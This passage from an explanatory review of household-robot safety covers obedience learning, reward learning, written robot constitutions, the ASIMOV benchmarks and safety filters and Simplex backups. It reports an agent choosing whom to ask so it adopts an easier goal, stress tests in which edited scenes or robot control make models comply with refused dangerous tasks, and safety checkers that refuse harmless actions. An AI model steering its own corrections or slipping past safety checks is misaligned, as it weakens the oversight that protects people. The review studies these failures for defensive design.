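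A robot of this last type can also detect when it is missing features. Milli and colleagues had it obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether weights estimated from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the robot has all the features it needs, they almost always should. When they often did not, the robot probably lacked a feature, so it kept obeying. Robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and the others did no worse.

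These results come from theory and simulations with one person and no physical robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now. A robot is especially poorly placed to judge whether to obey a stop button, since people tend to press it when the robot has misjudged the situation.

### When a robot can choose whom to ask

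In Milli and colleagues' model, the person's preferences are fixed before the robot learns anything. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, consider an agent whose actions can affect which reward function it learns while it tries to maximise that reward. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker, which earns a reward of 10, or a doctor, which earns 1, and the first answer is final.

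The drinks robot could face a similar choice, in which it adopts the goal of whichever person it asks. The father would tell it to leave all drinks on the kitchen counter, which is easy and earns 10. The grandmother would tell it to bring each drink to the person who asked for it, which is harder and earns 1. Asking the father would take 1 off the robot's total, because he is upstairs.

| Whom the robot asks | Reward if the goal is the counter | Reward if the goal is personal delivery |
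|---|---|---|
| Father | **9** | 0 |
| Grandmother | 10 | **1** |

For either goal, asking the grandmother gives the higher reward. But asking the father makes the counter the goal, so the robot expects a reward of 9 from asking him and 1 from asking her. It therefore goes upstairs to ask him, in effect choosing its goal by choosing its adviser.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the robot's actions can reveal the right reward function but cannot determine it. Formally, there must be a fixed probability $P(R \mid \mu)$ of each reward function $R$ in each possible world $\mu$, such that

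$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history of the robot's actions and observations. That history can change the robot's beliefs about which world it is in, but not which reward function is correct in that world. If the father and the grandmother were certain to agree, the drinks robot's learning process would meet this condition, since asking either would reveal the same answer.

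Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with software agents in a grid of 12 squares. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so it became a banker and scored 4.9 by its own measure. An agent bound to the mother's answer became a doctor and scored 0.9. In another test, each parent independently had an equal chance of giving either answer. The agent asked the father because he was nearer, and its expected score was 5.2. Judged by the mother's answer, which the researchers treated as correct, it scored only 2.45 on average.

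Their remedy is to specify in advance whose answer counts. The drinks robot's goal would be whatever the grandmother would say if asked, so it would gain nothing by going to the father instead. Designers still have to define "asking the grandmother" precisely enough that the robot doesn't accept a leading question or an old recording of her voice as asking her.

Learning from people can also conflict with human control. Armstrong and colleagues expect that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to push it towards a reward it can satisfy more easily. Designers want people to be able to correct a household robot at any time, but the robot could then influence those corrections. Amin and colleagues' robot has less scope for this because its training happens in separate rounds and it doesn't plan whom to ask. The risk would be greater for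 a robot that asks its users questions while maximising a reward based on their answers.

### Whose instructions count

Even if designers name one person in advance whose corrections the robot should follow, they must still decide who that should be. The owner may want quick deliveries, a visitor may want the robot to stay well away from her child, and the manufacturer may have set a speed limit that the owner finds absurd. If the robot treats all their corrections as evidence about one set of preferences, it may settle on a compromise that none of them accepts. For example, if the father steers it to half a metre from the children and the visitor pushes it back to two metres, an average of 1.25 metres would satisfy neither.

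Some research on personalised robots addresses a narrower version of this problem. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes ownership and the social norms around it among the things a household robot should learn, because ownership limits what the robot may do with a person's belongings. The robot's owner could then tell it to clear the table without authorising it to throw away a guest's letters.

A user's instructions may also reach the robot through another person. *Pack It My Way* (2026) notes that most studies of robot teaching involve one teacher and one robot, and don't isolate how an intermediary affects what the user communicates or how the robot carries out the user's corrections. When a 1X employee operates NEO remotely to do a chore, the employee's habits may enter the training data as if the household had chosen them.

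One reasonable arrangement would make it easier to restrict the robot than to give it more freedom. Anyone nearby could stop it or make it keep a greater distance. The owner could choose routes and habits within the manufacturer's limits, and only the manufacturer could relax those limits, after testing the change. Restricting the robot by mistake usually just delays a task, such as bringing a cup of tea, while giving it too much freedom could lead it to scald a child. But a bored child could keep the robot idle all afternoon, and stopping a robot that is bringing someone medicine could do harm. The arrangement also gives the most power to the manufacturer, which is not present and may profit from a faster robot. The robot must also recognise who is speaking, because if it mistakes a visitor for the owner, it will give the visitor the owner's powers.

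## Rules written in ordinary language

The manufacturer and the family both need a way to state their limits to the robot. A robot constitution lets them write those limits as sentences, which can mention things that no sensor measures directly, such as harm, permission or a nut allergy. But some system has to work out what a sentence means in a particular room before it can affect how the robot moves.

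### Asimov's Three Laws

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out three laws in his 1942 story "Runaround", and Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested them on modern AI models. In short form, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless that conflicts with the First Law.
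3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Read strictly, the rules require the robot to compare its options first by the harm they do to people. Obedience matters only between options that do equal harm, and self-protection breaks any remaining ties. Alphabetical order works the same way, since the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match.

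Suppose the father orders the drinks robot to bring the grandmother her tea. Any trip with a hot drink carries some risk of scalding someone. If every risk counts, the First Law forbids the trip and the robot must refuse the order. If only serious risks count, someone has to choose a threshold, because the law doesn't specify one.

The robot also needs to compare the risk of making the trip with the risk of not making it. Suppose the robot would scald someone once in 100,000 trips, while the grandmother would scald herself once in 2,000 if she fetched her own tea. Staying in the kitchen is then 50 times as dangerous as going, so the ban on harm through inaction requires the robot to deliver the tea. The same reasoning might require it to take her kettle away permanently, unless losing her independence also counts as harm.

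The robot has to make similar judgements to apply the lower laws. Under the Second Law, a toddler's order for hot tea has the same standing as the father's, so the robot can treat them differently only if it predicts harm. If the robot slips on the rug, the Third Law favours dropping the mug to grab the door frame, but the robot first has to predict where the tea will land.

Asimov built his plot on such a problem. A robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch a vital material on Mercury but detects danger to itself at the source. If the laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would obey the order. In the story, however, the laws vary in strength, and the casually given order only balances Speedy's unusually strong Third Law. Speedy runs in circles until a man deliberately puts himself in danger and the First Law outweighs both.

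Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni made an early attempt to compute the First Law in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They worked with software agents, not physical robots. Rather than define harm in general, they had people list conditions that the agent had to respect, and a planning program checked each candidate plan against the list. A "don't disturb" condition ruled out any plan that would make it false. A "restore" condition allowed a temporary change, as long as the plan undid it by the end. For the drinks robot, "the baby is asleep" could be a "don't disturb" condition and "the hall door is closed" a "restore" condition. A program can check both if it knows what each action will do, but harm then covers only what someone thought to list.

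### From a sentence to a decision

Sermanet and colleagues recall that as late as 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English and nobody knew how to program that. With large language models, designers can now put a robot constitution into the prompt, the text a model receives with each request, without retraining the model.

Before the drinks robot acts on "give the mug to the boy", the model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the situation and the proposed instruction. It answers yes or no to whether the instruction violates the constitution. In the version that Sermanet and colleagues tested, it also gives a reason, cites a rule and suggests a safer instruction. In one of their examples, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flags a violation, cites a rule about fire hazards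 and suggests turning off the stove first. A planner can then drop the original instruction, replace it or pass it on to the policy.

If one model both plans and judges, a single misreading affects both tasks. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate, protected model that checks the planner's instructions before they reach the robot's body. They did not build the whole system, but they tried the check on seven dangerous commands that an earlier study had obtained from a manipulated driving model. With some constitutions, the checker rejected all seven. It also did so with no constitution, once its prompt included a request for step-by-step reasoning and a reminder that the situation was real. Since every command was dangerous, a checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well.

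A live demonstration showed that the model could reject harmless actions. Over a video call, it accepted cutting a banana with a knife and rejected cutting when a hand was on the board instead. In another session, it rejected cutting the banana, citing a rule about fragile items. A drinks robot that interpreted "fragile" so broadly might refuse to pick up a teacup.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how often such verdicts match human judgement. Many of its scenes began as frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous addition to each frame, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it in. The model then wrote situations and instructions for the new picture.

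Other questions came from records of injuries treated in about 100 American emergency departments. A model retold cases from 2023 from the point of view of the injured person or a bystander, and added actions that would make the injury more or less likely. The benchmark also includes ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction, and a small set of scenes that the researchers collected by hand so that the answer depends on the picture. For example, one has to see what "this" is to judge whether "place paper under this" or "place finger under this" is harmful. People marked which instructions in the evaluation questions were undesirable, providing 1,140 labels.

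The process that produced the image questions also had the model write a rule to prevent each imagined accident, such as one against pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A program then assembled a constitution from the long list, adding a rule only if it covered something new and caused no ethical conflict.

The researchers also had a model amend the rules. The model generated a case in which a rule would work badly, rewrote the rule to handle that case, and then repeated the process. Asimov's First Law, for instance, could stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation, because surgery injures the patient. An amendment about minimising harm would let the robot operate.

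People still need to edit the generated rules. One told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues suggest a healthcare facility might want such a rule, but it could keep the drinks robot from leaving the kitchen.

### What the score measures

The benchmark's score, called alignment, is the percentage of instructions on which the model's verdict agrees with the human label. The researchers tested each constitution twice. In the second test, they told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly, so that correct answers would have to come from the rules. The table shows some of the alignment scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

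| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Three Laws, amended five times | 806 | 83.3 | 53.4 | 68.3 |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| The same 32, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

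Amendment raised the average for the 32 generated rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, but about two-thirds of that gain came from the test with reversed values. In the normal test, the unamended rules did worse than no constitution, and the amended ones did about three percentage points better than none. That comparison favours the constitution, because the model without one was asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Amendment can also make rules worse, as it did with the Three Laws.

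The score counts a missed danger and a needless refusal as equal errors, though in a home they are not equally serious. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 instructions to the drinks robot are dangerous, and the checker correctly classifies 90 per cent of the dangerous instructions and 90 per cent of the harmless ones. It will stop nine dangerous instructions and miss one, but also refuse 99 harmless ones. Only one refusal in twelve will be justified, and the family may look for a way to switch the checker off.

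These tests evaluate a model's judgments about pictures and text, not a robot's movements. A model can correctly decide that the mug should go to the grandmother instead of the toddler, while the lower-level policy that controls the robot's movements swings the mug over the toddler's head on the way.

### Physical limits and layered safety

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of September 2025 on ASIMOV-2.0, the next version of the benchmark, which dealt more directly with physical danger. Given a written scene, the best three models named the most likely type of injury with an average accuracy of 92.3 per cent. The best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was much lower, at 74 per cent.

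The models did worse still when a rule concerned the robot's own limits. Under one such rule, the robot could lift 10 kilograms per arm, needed both arms for anything heavier and could not lift more than 20. The model was shown a picture and had to point to the objects the robot could handle. Across 164 pairs of rules and pictures, the models' violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent. After extra training on only 200 examples, a robotics model had a lower rate than any of them, so this weakness may be fairly easy to reduce.

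Jindal and colleagues also showed the models short generated videos and asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. In 56 per cent of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer, in which time a drinks robot moving at one metre per second covers half a metre.

Google DeepMind therefore doesn't rely on verdicts alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a system with two models. One plans, talks to people and checks whether each step has succeeded, and the other turns its instructions into movements. For safety, the planning model reasons about the consequences of an action, while lower-level physical safety systems handle matters such as avoiding collisions. In the team's tests on ASIMOV-2.0, the planning model recognised risks better than its predecessor.

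In this design, models can trigger the physical systems when they judge it necessary. This helps with dangers that can't be detected by measuring distance, such as a spill on the floor. But a safeguard that relies on a model's signal fails if the model doesn't detect the danger, while one that measures distance itself doesn't depend on the model for detection.

The same issue arises in Google DeepMind's newest release, announced on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the new planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if someone comes too close. She calls it the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby, but gives no scores.

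The release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests decisions made during a task. For example, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests involving the action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls such testing necessary but insufficient because it does not certify a complete system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

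### How far a written rule depends on the model

The main objection to robot constitutions is that a written rule is only as stable as the model that interprets it. Some evidence comes from the first ASIMOV benchmark, where a constitution that said only "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in the normal test, almost as much as the 32 amended rules. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that such a score may reflect the model more than the constitution.

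They expect a specific rule, such as "Do not exit the fenced area", to depend less on the model's values because it leaves little to interpret. But an engineer could write that rule as ordinary code. The rules that most need ordinary language, such as those about harm or respect, also leave the most for the model to interpret.

The same wording may also work differently in different models. On the injury questions, adding Asimov's laws raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 89.7 to 87.6. These differences may be due to chance, since there were only 163 human labels. Still, a manufacturer cannot assume that a constitution tested on one model will work as well on its replacement, and further training can change how a model interprets a rule.

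A model's verdict can also change when an edit to the scene leaves the danger the same. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini Robotics ER 2 a constitution and collected 846 tasks that it refused. When they edited one everyday object into the picture, the model complied in 5.7 per cent of trials on average, compared with 0.24 per cent when they repeated the original picture. No robot carried out the plans. The refusals that changed most easily concerned dangers that were apparent only from the instruction and the scene together. Designers have most reason to want a model's judgement in such cases.

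A model's actions can also differ from its judgments. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) compared what seven leading models refused in text with what they refused when controlling a two-armed robot. The study tested refusals that the models had learned in training, not a written constitution. One of its five tasks was to put a can of compressed air on a burner, where it might explode.

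The models refused 73 per cent of the text requests but only 18 to 25 per cent of the tasks in simulation, depending on how they controlled the robot. On the physical robot, six models that set the position of its grippers refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

Missing information does not fully explain the gap. When the researchers listed the objects and asked the models to write a plan for a robot, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples. With the same list, models controlling the simulated robot never refused it. The study used only one wording per task, so the exact rates may not hold for other requests.

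These results give designers a reason to add a separate safety check, as Sermanet and colleagues propose, instead of relying on a model to flag problems in the middle of a task. The check would still depend on identifying objects correctly, and misidentifying an object was the most common failure that Sun and colleagues found on the physical robot.

But ordinary language covers cases no engineer could list. If designers program the no-collision rule as a minimum distance, a robot can obey it and still hand a toddler a mug of boiling tea. They can add a rule about children and hot drinks, but they will not think of every hazard in a house, such as a guest's nut allergy or a soft toy on the stove. A model can apply a general rule to many of these cases. Sermanet and colleagues generated their rules only from edited pictures, yet a set of six raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the hospital injury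 questions from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent.

The reply is right about coverage, but it doesn't make any single verdict dependable. A designer can accept that for rules whose occasional failure does little damage, such as asking before clearing away a half-full cup. The rule against giving a toddler boiling tea also needs a physical safeguard, which could be a mug with a locking lid or a dispenser that stops at a safe temperature whenever the family has children in the house. The constitution would then add protection in cases the safeguard doesn't cover, and a misreading would be less likely to cause a burn.

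## Rules enforced by a separate controller

A safety filter is software meant to prevent harm whatever actions the robot's policy proposes. Similarly, a mug with a locking lid protects a toddler however the robot's planner interprets a rule about hot drinks.

### Checking actions, not reasons

Suppose overnight retraining has left the drinks robot with a habit of cutting past the grandmother's armchair at full speed. The filter has no record of the habit or of the training that caused it. It works only with the robot's situation and the proposed movement, so it treats a dangerous proposal the same way whether the old policy, the new policy or a random number generator produced it. In symbols,

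$$\text{executed action} = F(\text{history}, \text{proposed action})$$

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a filter as a function $F$ of this form. The policy's weights don't appear in the function, so changing them cannot change $F$.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a paper from a robotics company, describes a design in which a learned model ranks several candidate movements and a fixed check removes any that break a limit. The paper states as a proposition that the robot enforces the same limits however badly the learned parts perform, because no movement reaches the motors without passing the check.

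They also state that the robot may still fail at its task, and that the check covers only hazards that appear in its description of the robot and the room. An unexpected load or a blind spot in the sensors invalidates the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the filter's code to stay the same, but Zhou and colleagues count controller code among the parts that a self-improving robot may update.

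### Shields built from logical rules

A *shield* is a filter that a program computes from a rule written in logic. The rule is usually written in temporal logic, which adds words about time to "and", "or" and "if". For example, $G(\text{hot} \rightarrow \text{slow})$ means that at every step, if the mug is hot, the robot is moving slowly. $X$ means "at the next step", so $G(\text{pour} \rightarrow X\,\text{lid})$ means that the robot always closes the lid straight after pouring.

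In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues apply this method to rules that are broken at a definite moment, such as "Never touch the armchair." The rule "The grandmother eventually gets her tea" has no such moment, because the tea could always still arrive.

Designers also supply a simplified model, with a limited number of states, of the robot's surroundings. The program treats the robot and its surroundings as opponents in a game and finds every state from which the robot can obey the rule whatever the surroundings do. The shield then permits only actions that keep the robot in those states.

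In a simple model, the hall is a row of squares with the armchair on square 0. At each step the robot chooses a speed of 0, 1 or 2, which can differ from its previous speed by at most 1, and moves that many squares toward the armchair. If it is on square 3 and stays at speed 2, it lands on square 1, which is empty. But from there it can slow only to speed 1, which takes it into the armchair. A check of only the next square would allow the move to square 1, but the shield forbids it and makes the robot slow to speed 1, so that it can stop on square 2. Alshiekh and colleagues give the similar example of a car that has to brake long before it reaches a cliff.

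A shield can come before the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or come after the policy and replace any unsafe choice. In either place, it leaves safe actions alone. Designers can instead build the logical rule into training, but then, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out, they have to repeat the work whenever the rule, the reward or the surroundings change.

Shields become harder to design when some risk is unavoidable. The original kind blocks any action that could later lead to a violation, even if that violation is unlikely. In a house where a child might run round any corner, such a shield could keep the drinks robot in the kitchen. Designers might prefer a rule that limits the probability of an accident, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce such a rule without also blocking some policies that obey it.

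A household robot carrying tea illustrates their proof. A coin toss decides whether the robot finds the left or the right door open. Behind either door it can walk, which never spills the tea, or rush, which always does. The rule allows spills on at most half of all trips. A policy of rushing behind only one of the doors obeys the rule, but a policy of rushing behind both breaks it. The shield observes only one door on each trip, so it cannot distinguish these policies. If it allows rushing behind both doors, it lets through the policy that breaks the rule, and if it forbids rushing behind either door, it blocks the policy of rushing only behind that door, which obeys the rule.

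### Barrier functions and braking

Distance and speed vary continuously, so a row of squares describes them only roughly. A *control barrier function* is a formula $h$ that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. The filter keeps $h$ from falling below zero.

Suppose the drinks robot is at distance $d$ from a person who is standing still, and is moving straight towards them at speed $v$. If its greatest braking is $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. The distance left over is

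$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

As the robot moves, $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, and $v$ changes at the rate $u$, the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Therefore

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{vu}{a}$$

The filter lets $h$ fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero:

$$-v - \frac{vu}{a} \geq -\alpha h$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its spare distance. Under this condition, $h$ can shrink no faster than $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

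With $d = 0.5$ m, $v = 1$ m/s, $a = 2$ m/s² and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the stopping distance is 0.25 m, so $h = 0.25$ m. The condition becomes $-1 - u/2 \geq -0.25$, which gives $u \leq -1.5$ m/s². If the policy outputs $u = 0$, which would keep the speed constant, the filter substitutes $-1.5$ m/s², the nearest permitted value. The filter leaves an output of $-1.8$ m/s² unchanged because it meets the condition.

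With the same settings, the filter would have started slowing a robot travelling at 1 m/s when it was 1.25 m from the person. With $\alpha = 4$, it would have started at 0.5 m and braked harder. Both settings keep $h$ at or above zero, so $\alpha$ affects how cautious the approach looks but not whether the robot can stop.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The person stays still, and the robot moves in a straight line towards them.
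- $d$ is the true gap between the person and the nearest part of the robot, including the mug, and the sensors report $d$ and $v$ correctly and without delay.
- The robot can always brake at 2 m/s², with this load and on this floor.
- The motors deliver the chosen acceleration immediately, and the filter acts continuously. At 1 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds uses up 10 cm.
- $h$ is at least zero when the filter starts work.
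- Braking does no harm itself, and the robot may come right up to the person as long as it has stopped by the time it touches them.

Few families would accept the last assumption. To keep a gap of 0.3 m, designers can replace $d$ with $d - 0.3$. In the example $h$ is then $-0.05$ m, so the robot is already too close to stop 0.3 m away, and the filter should have acted earlier. Braking at 2 m/s² also tilts the surface of the tea by about 11 degrees, which raises it by 8 mm at the front of a mug 8 cm wide, not counting any sloshing.

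Full braking always meets the condition in this example because the formula for $h$ includes the robot's braking limit. But barrier functions do not in general guarantee that the motors can deliver the required action (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). Engineers also need a good description of how the robot moves, which is much harder to write for a humanoid than for a cart in a straight hall.

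Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use another method, a model predictive safety filter. At each step, it simulates the robot's next movements and searches for a path to a set of states in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. This method leaves engineers less to work out in advance but requires more computation while the robot is moving.

### Switching to a backup controller

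The *Simplex* design leaves the policy's actions unchanged until a monitor determines that the robot is about to lose its last chance of staying safe. A backup controller then takes over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software on running systems. A robot that keeps learning presents much the same problem, because its policy changes while it is in use.

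Traditionally, engineers certify the monitor and the backup controller in advance. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, the machine then stays under proper control even if the main controller has bugs. The backup controller can be simple because it doesn't have to do the main controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this difference as fundamental to Simplex. The drinks robot's backup controller needs to bring the robot and the mug to rest, but it doesn't need to find the grandmother.

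The monitor needs a rule for when to switch to the backup controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of *recoverable* states, from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor switches slightly before the machine leaves this set, because the machine keeps moving between checks.

If the backup controller brakes at 2 m/s², the drinks robot's recoverable states are those with $h \geq 0$. Suppose the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, it can accelerate as hard as it brakes, and its monitor checks every 0.05 seconds. Then $h$ can fall by at most 2 metres per second, or 0.1 m between checks, so the monitor switches to the backup when $h$ drops below 0.1 m. At top speed, it switches 35 cm from the person, whereas the barrier filter in the earlier example was already braking at 50 cm.

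Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare the weaknesses of the two approaches. Filters that correct each action can make a robot jerk back and forth. Simplex lets the policy act only within the backup controller's certified region, so if that region is estimated cautiously, Simplex takes control away too early. Their design for mobile robots switches between several backup controllers to enlarge the region.

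The backup controller also has to hand control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design it never does. With that design, the drinks robot would stand in the hall after one alarm until someone restarted it. Phan and colleagues propose rules for returning control and use the neural controller's unsafe outputs to retrain it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that also returns control once the robot is safe and stable.

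Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that relies mostly on proofs about the backup controller and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach and check safety while the system runs. They prove that their design is safe, and in a case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. Designers can therefore use a backup controller too complicated to verify in advance, but the runtime checks still need a correct model of the aircraft.

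### A safe way to stop

The obvious backup is to cut the power. An arm fixed to a table usually has joint brakes that clamp when the power goes off, so the arm holds its position. A standing humanoid balances by making constant small movements, so it falls without power.

It also falls quickly. If the robot is modelled as a uniform rigid rod 1.8 m tall that pivots at its feet, a lean of 2 degrees grows to about 17 degrees in one second. This model assumes the joints lock. If they go limp, the knees buckle as well. In Simplex terms, cutting the power to a standing humanoid is a backup controller with no recoverable states. A better backup controller would plant both feet, hold the mug level and away from people, and lower the body into a stable crouch before switching off the motors.

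Standing still isn't always safe either. A home robot that halts in a doorway might block the only way out of a burning room, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

Zhong and colleagues set out a sequence of fallbacks for when no proposed movement passes the check. The robot first performs a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which it is allowed to operate. If that isn't enough, it retraces its last movements to a state where it had a permitted action, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control. They insist that each type of robot needs its own check, because stopping distance depends on the body. Robots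 of different builds could use the same policy but would still need separate braking limits to be safe.

An emergency stop button that cuts the power works even if the robot's software has crashed, but the robot may fall. A controlled crouch is safer, but it needs a charged battery and working motors, sensors and code. Designers could have the button start the crouch along with a timer that cuts the power if the robot isn't stable within a few seconds. The robot could still fall, but only if the crouch had already failed.

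### Testing a shield on learned policies

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what a shield adds to a policy that has already learned from safe examples. The researchers tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on 900 simulated episodes in which a robot arm had to avoid objects or hands. One version had extra training on 19,664 safe demonstrations. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

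| Policy in simulation | Episodes with a violation (%) | Task completed without a violation (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1 | 6.7 | 22.2 |
| Original with shield | 22.7 | 14.6 | 62.7 |
| Safety-trained | 52.6 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| Safety-trained with shield | 6.1 | 25.6 | 68.3 |

After safety training, more than half of the episodes still included a violation. The shield prevented most of these violations but hardly changed how often the robot completed its task safely, so overall the prevented violations became harmless failures. A competing filter based on a barrier function reduced the safety-trained policy's violation rate only to 37.7 per cent.

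The physical test used a different policy. The researchers trained it to move a carrot with a Franka arm on a table without obstacles, then put an obstacle in the way. The arm completed the task without contact with the obstacle in 20 of 20 attempts with the shield and 0 of 20 without it. Because the policy's training included no obstacles, this result doesn't measure what a shield adds to safety training. Twenty successes in 20 attempts are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

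The shield works from images that record depth as well as colour. A language model identifies the target and the destination from the instruction, and another model finds them in the picture. The shield has to permit contact with these objects, because otherwise the robot could not pick anything up. It treats everything else as an obstacle.

It then predicts where the gripper and any object in it will go over the next few actions. In the simulated tests, it looked five actions (a quarter of a second) ahead and used a threshold of 6.67 cm. The robot carries out only the actions before the first predicted breach. If the first action would breach the threshold, the arm moves a short way up and away from the obstacle, then checks again.

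The geometry depends on other learned models, though not on the policy. If one of those models mistook a child's hand for the place to put the mug, the shield would permit contact with the hand.

### What a filter costs

A filter can leave tasks undone, as the simulated results show. If a policy keeps proposing the same forbidden movement, the robot makes no progress and may repeatedly advance and retreat, which engineers call chattering. Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often a robot uses its fallbacks as well as how often it collides, because a robot that constantly stops is safe but useless. Giving the filter several proposals can help. In their simulated tests, using a learned model to rank the permitted proposals raised the success rate by 7 percentage points compared with a shield alone.

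Another remedy is to train the policy with the filter in place. The robot can then practise without accidents, and its policy learns what happens when the filter intervenes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried this on a Crazyflie, a small drone, in simulation and in real flight. Training with the filter ended violations during practice and reduced chattering. A policy trained without the filter followed its intended path poorly once the researchers added it.

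But the policy may come to lean on the filter. Suppose the drinks robot proposes to keep its speed half a metre from the grandmother, and the filter brakes for it. The training record pairs the reckless proposal with a smooth stop and a successful delivery, so the policy has no reason to learn to brake. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward $r$:

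$$r' = r - \lambda\,(u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}})^2$$

In the braking example, the filter changes the proposed action from 0 to $-1.5$, so the penalty is $2.25\lambda$. A policy that brakes by itself incurs no penalty. The weight $\lambda$ affects what the robot learns, and the researchers warn that even with the penalty, the final policy is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions.

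Other researchers see less reason for the policy itself to learn safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) presents a proof that a policy trained behind a filter, with no information about the filter, eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof applies to the policy and filter together, given as much training as needed. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) adds that using the same filter in training and operation is critical, because the policy learns to work with that particular filter.

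Neither result protects people if someone later removes the filter. A manufacturer might remove it to save computing time, or because the robot has a perfect record. The drinks robot relied on the filter to brake half a metre from the grandmother. Without it, a robot moving at 1 m/s would reach her half a second after passing that point. Methods such as CBF-RL, which aim to do without a filter at run time, leave the rule where the next update can change it.

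A perfect safety record may be misleading if the robot logs only the actions it carried out, because a policy that proposes an action that would cause a collision every day looks the same as one that never does. Suppose the filter changes 2 in every 1,000 actions in January and 80 in every 1,000 in June, with no collisions in either month. Only a log of the proposed actions would show that the policy had become more dangerous. Engineers can record the proposed action, the executed action and the reason for any difference. They can also run each new policy in simulation with the filter switched off and count how often it breaks the rules.

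### Rules that a filter cannot check

A filter can only enforce rules stated in terms of things it can measure or calculate. Some household rules can be restated accurately in those terms, but others lose much of their meaning.

| Rule | What a filter can check | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run into anyone | Whether the robot can stop within the gap | Someone walking into the robot from behind |
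| Stay out of the bedroom | The robot's position on a map | Looking in through the open door |
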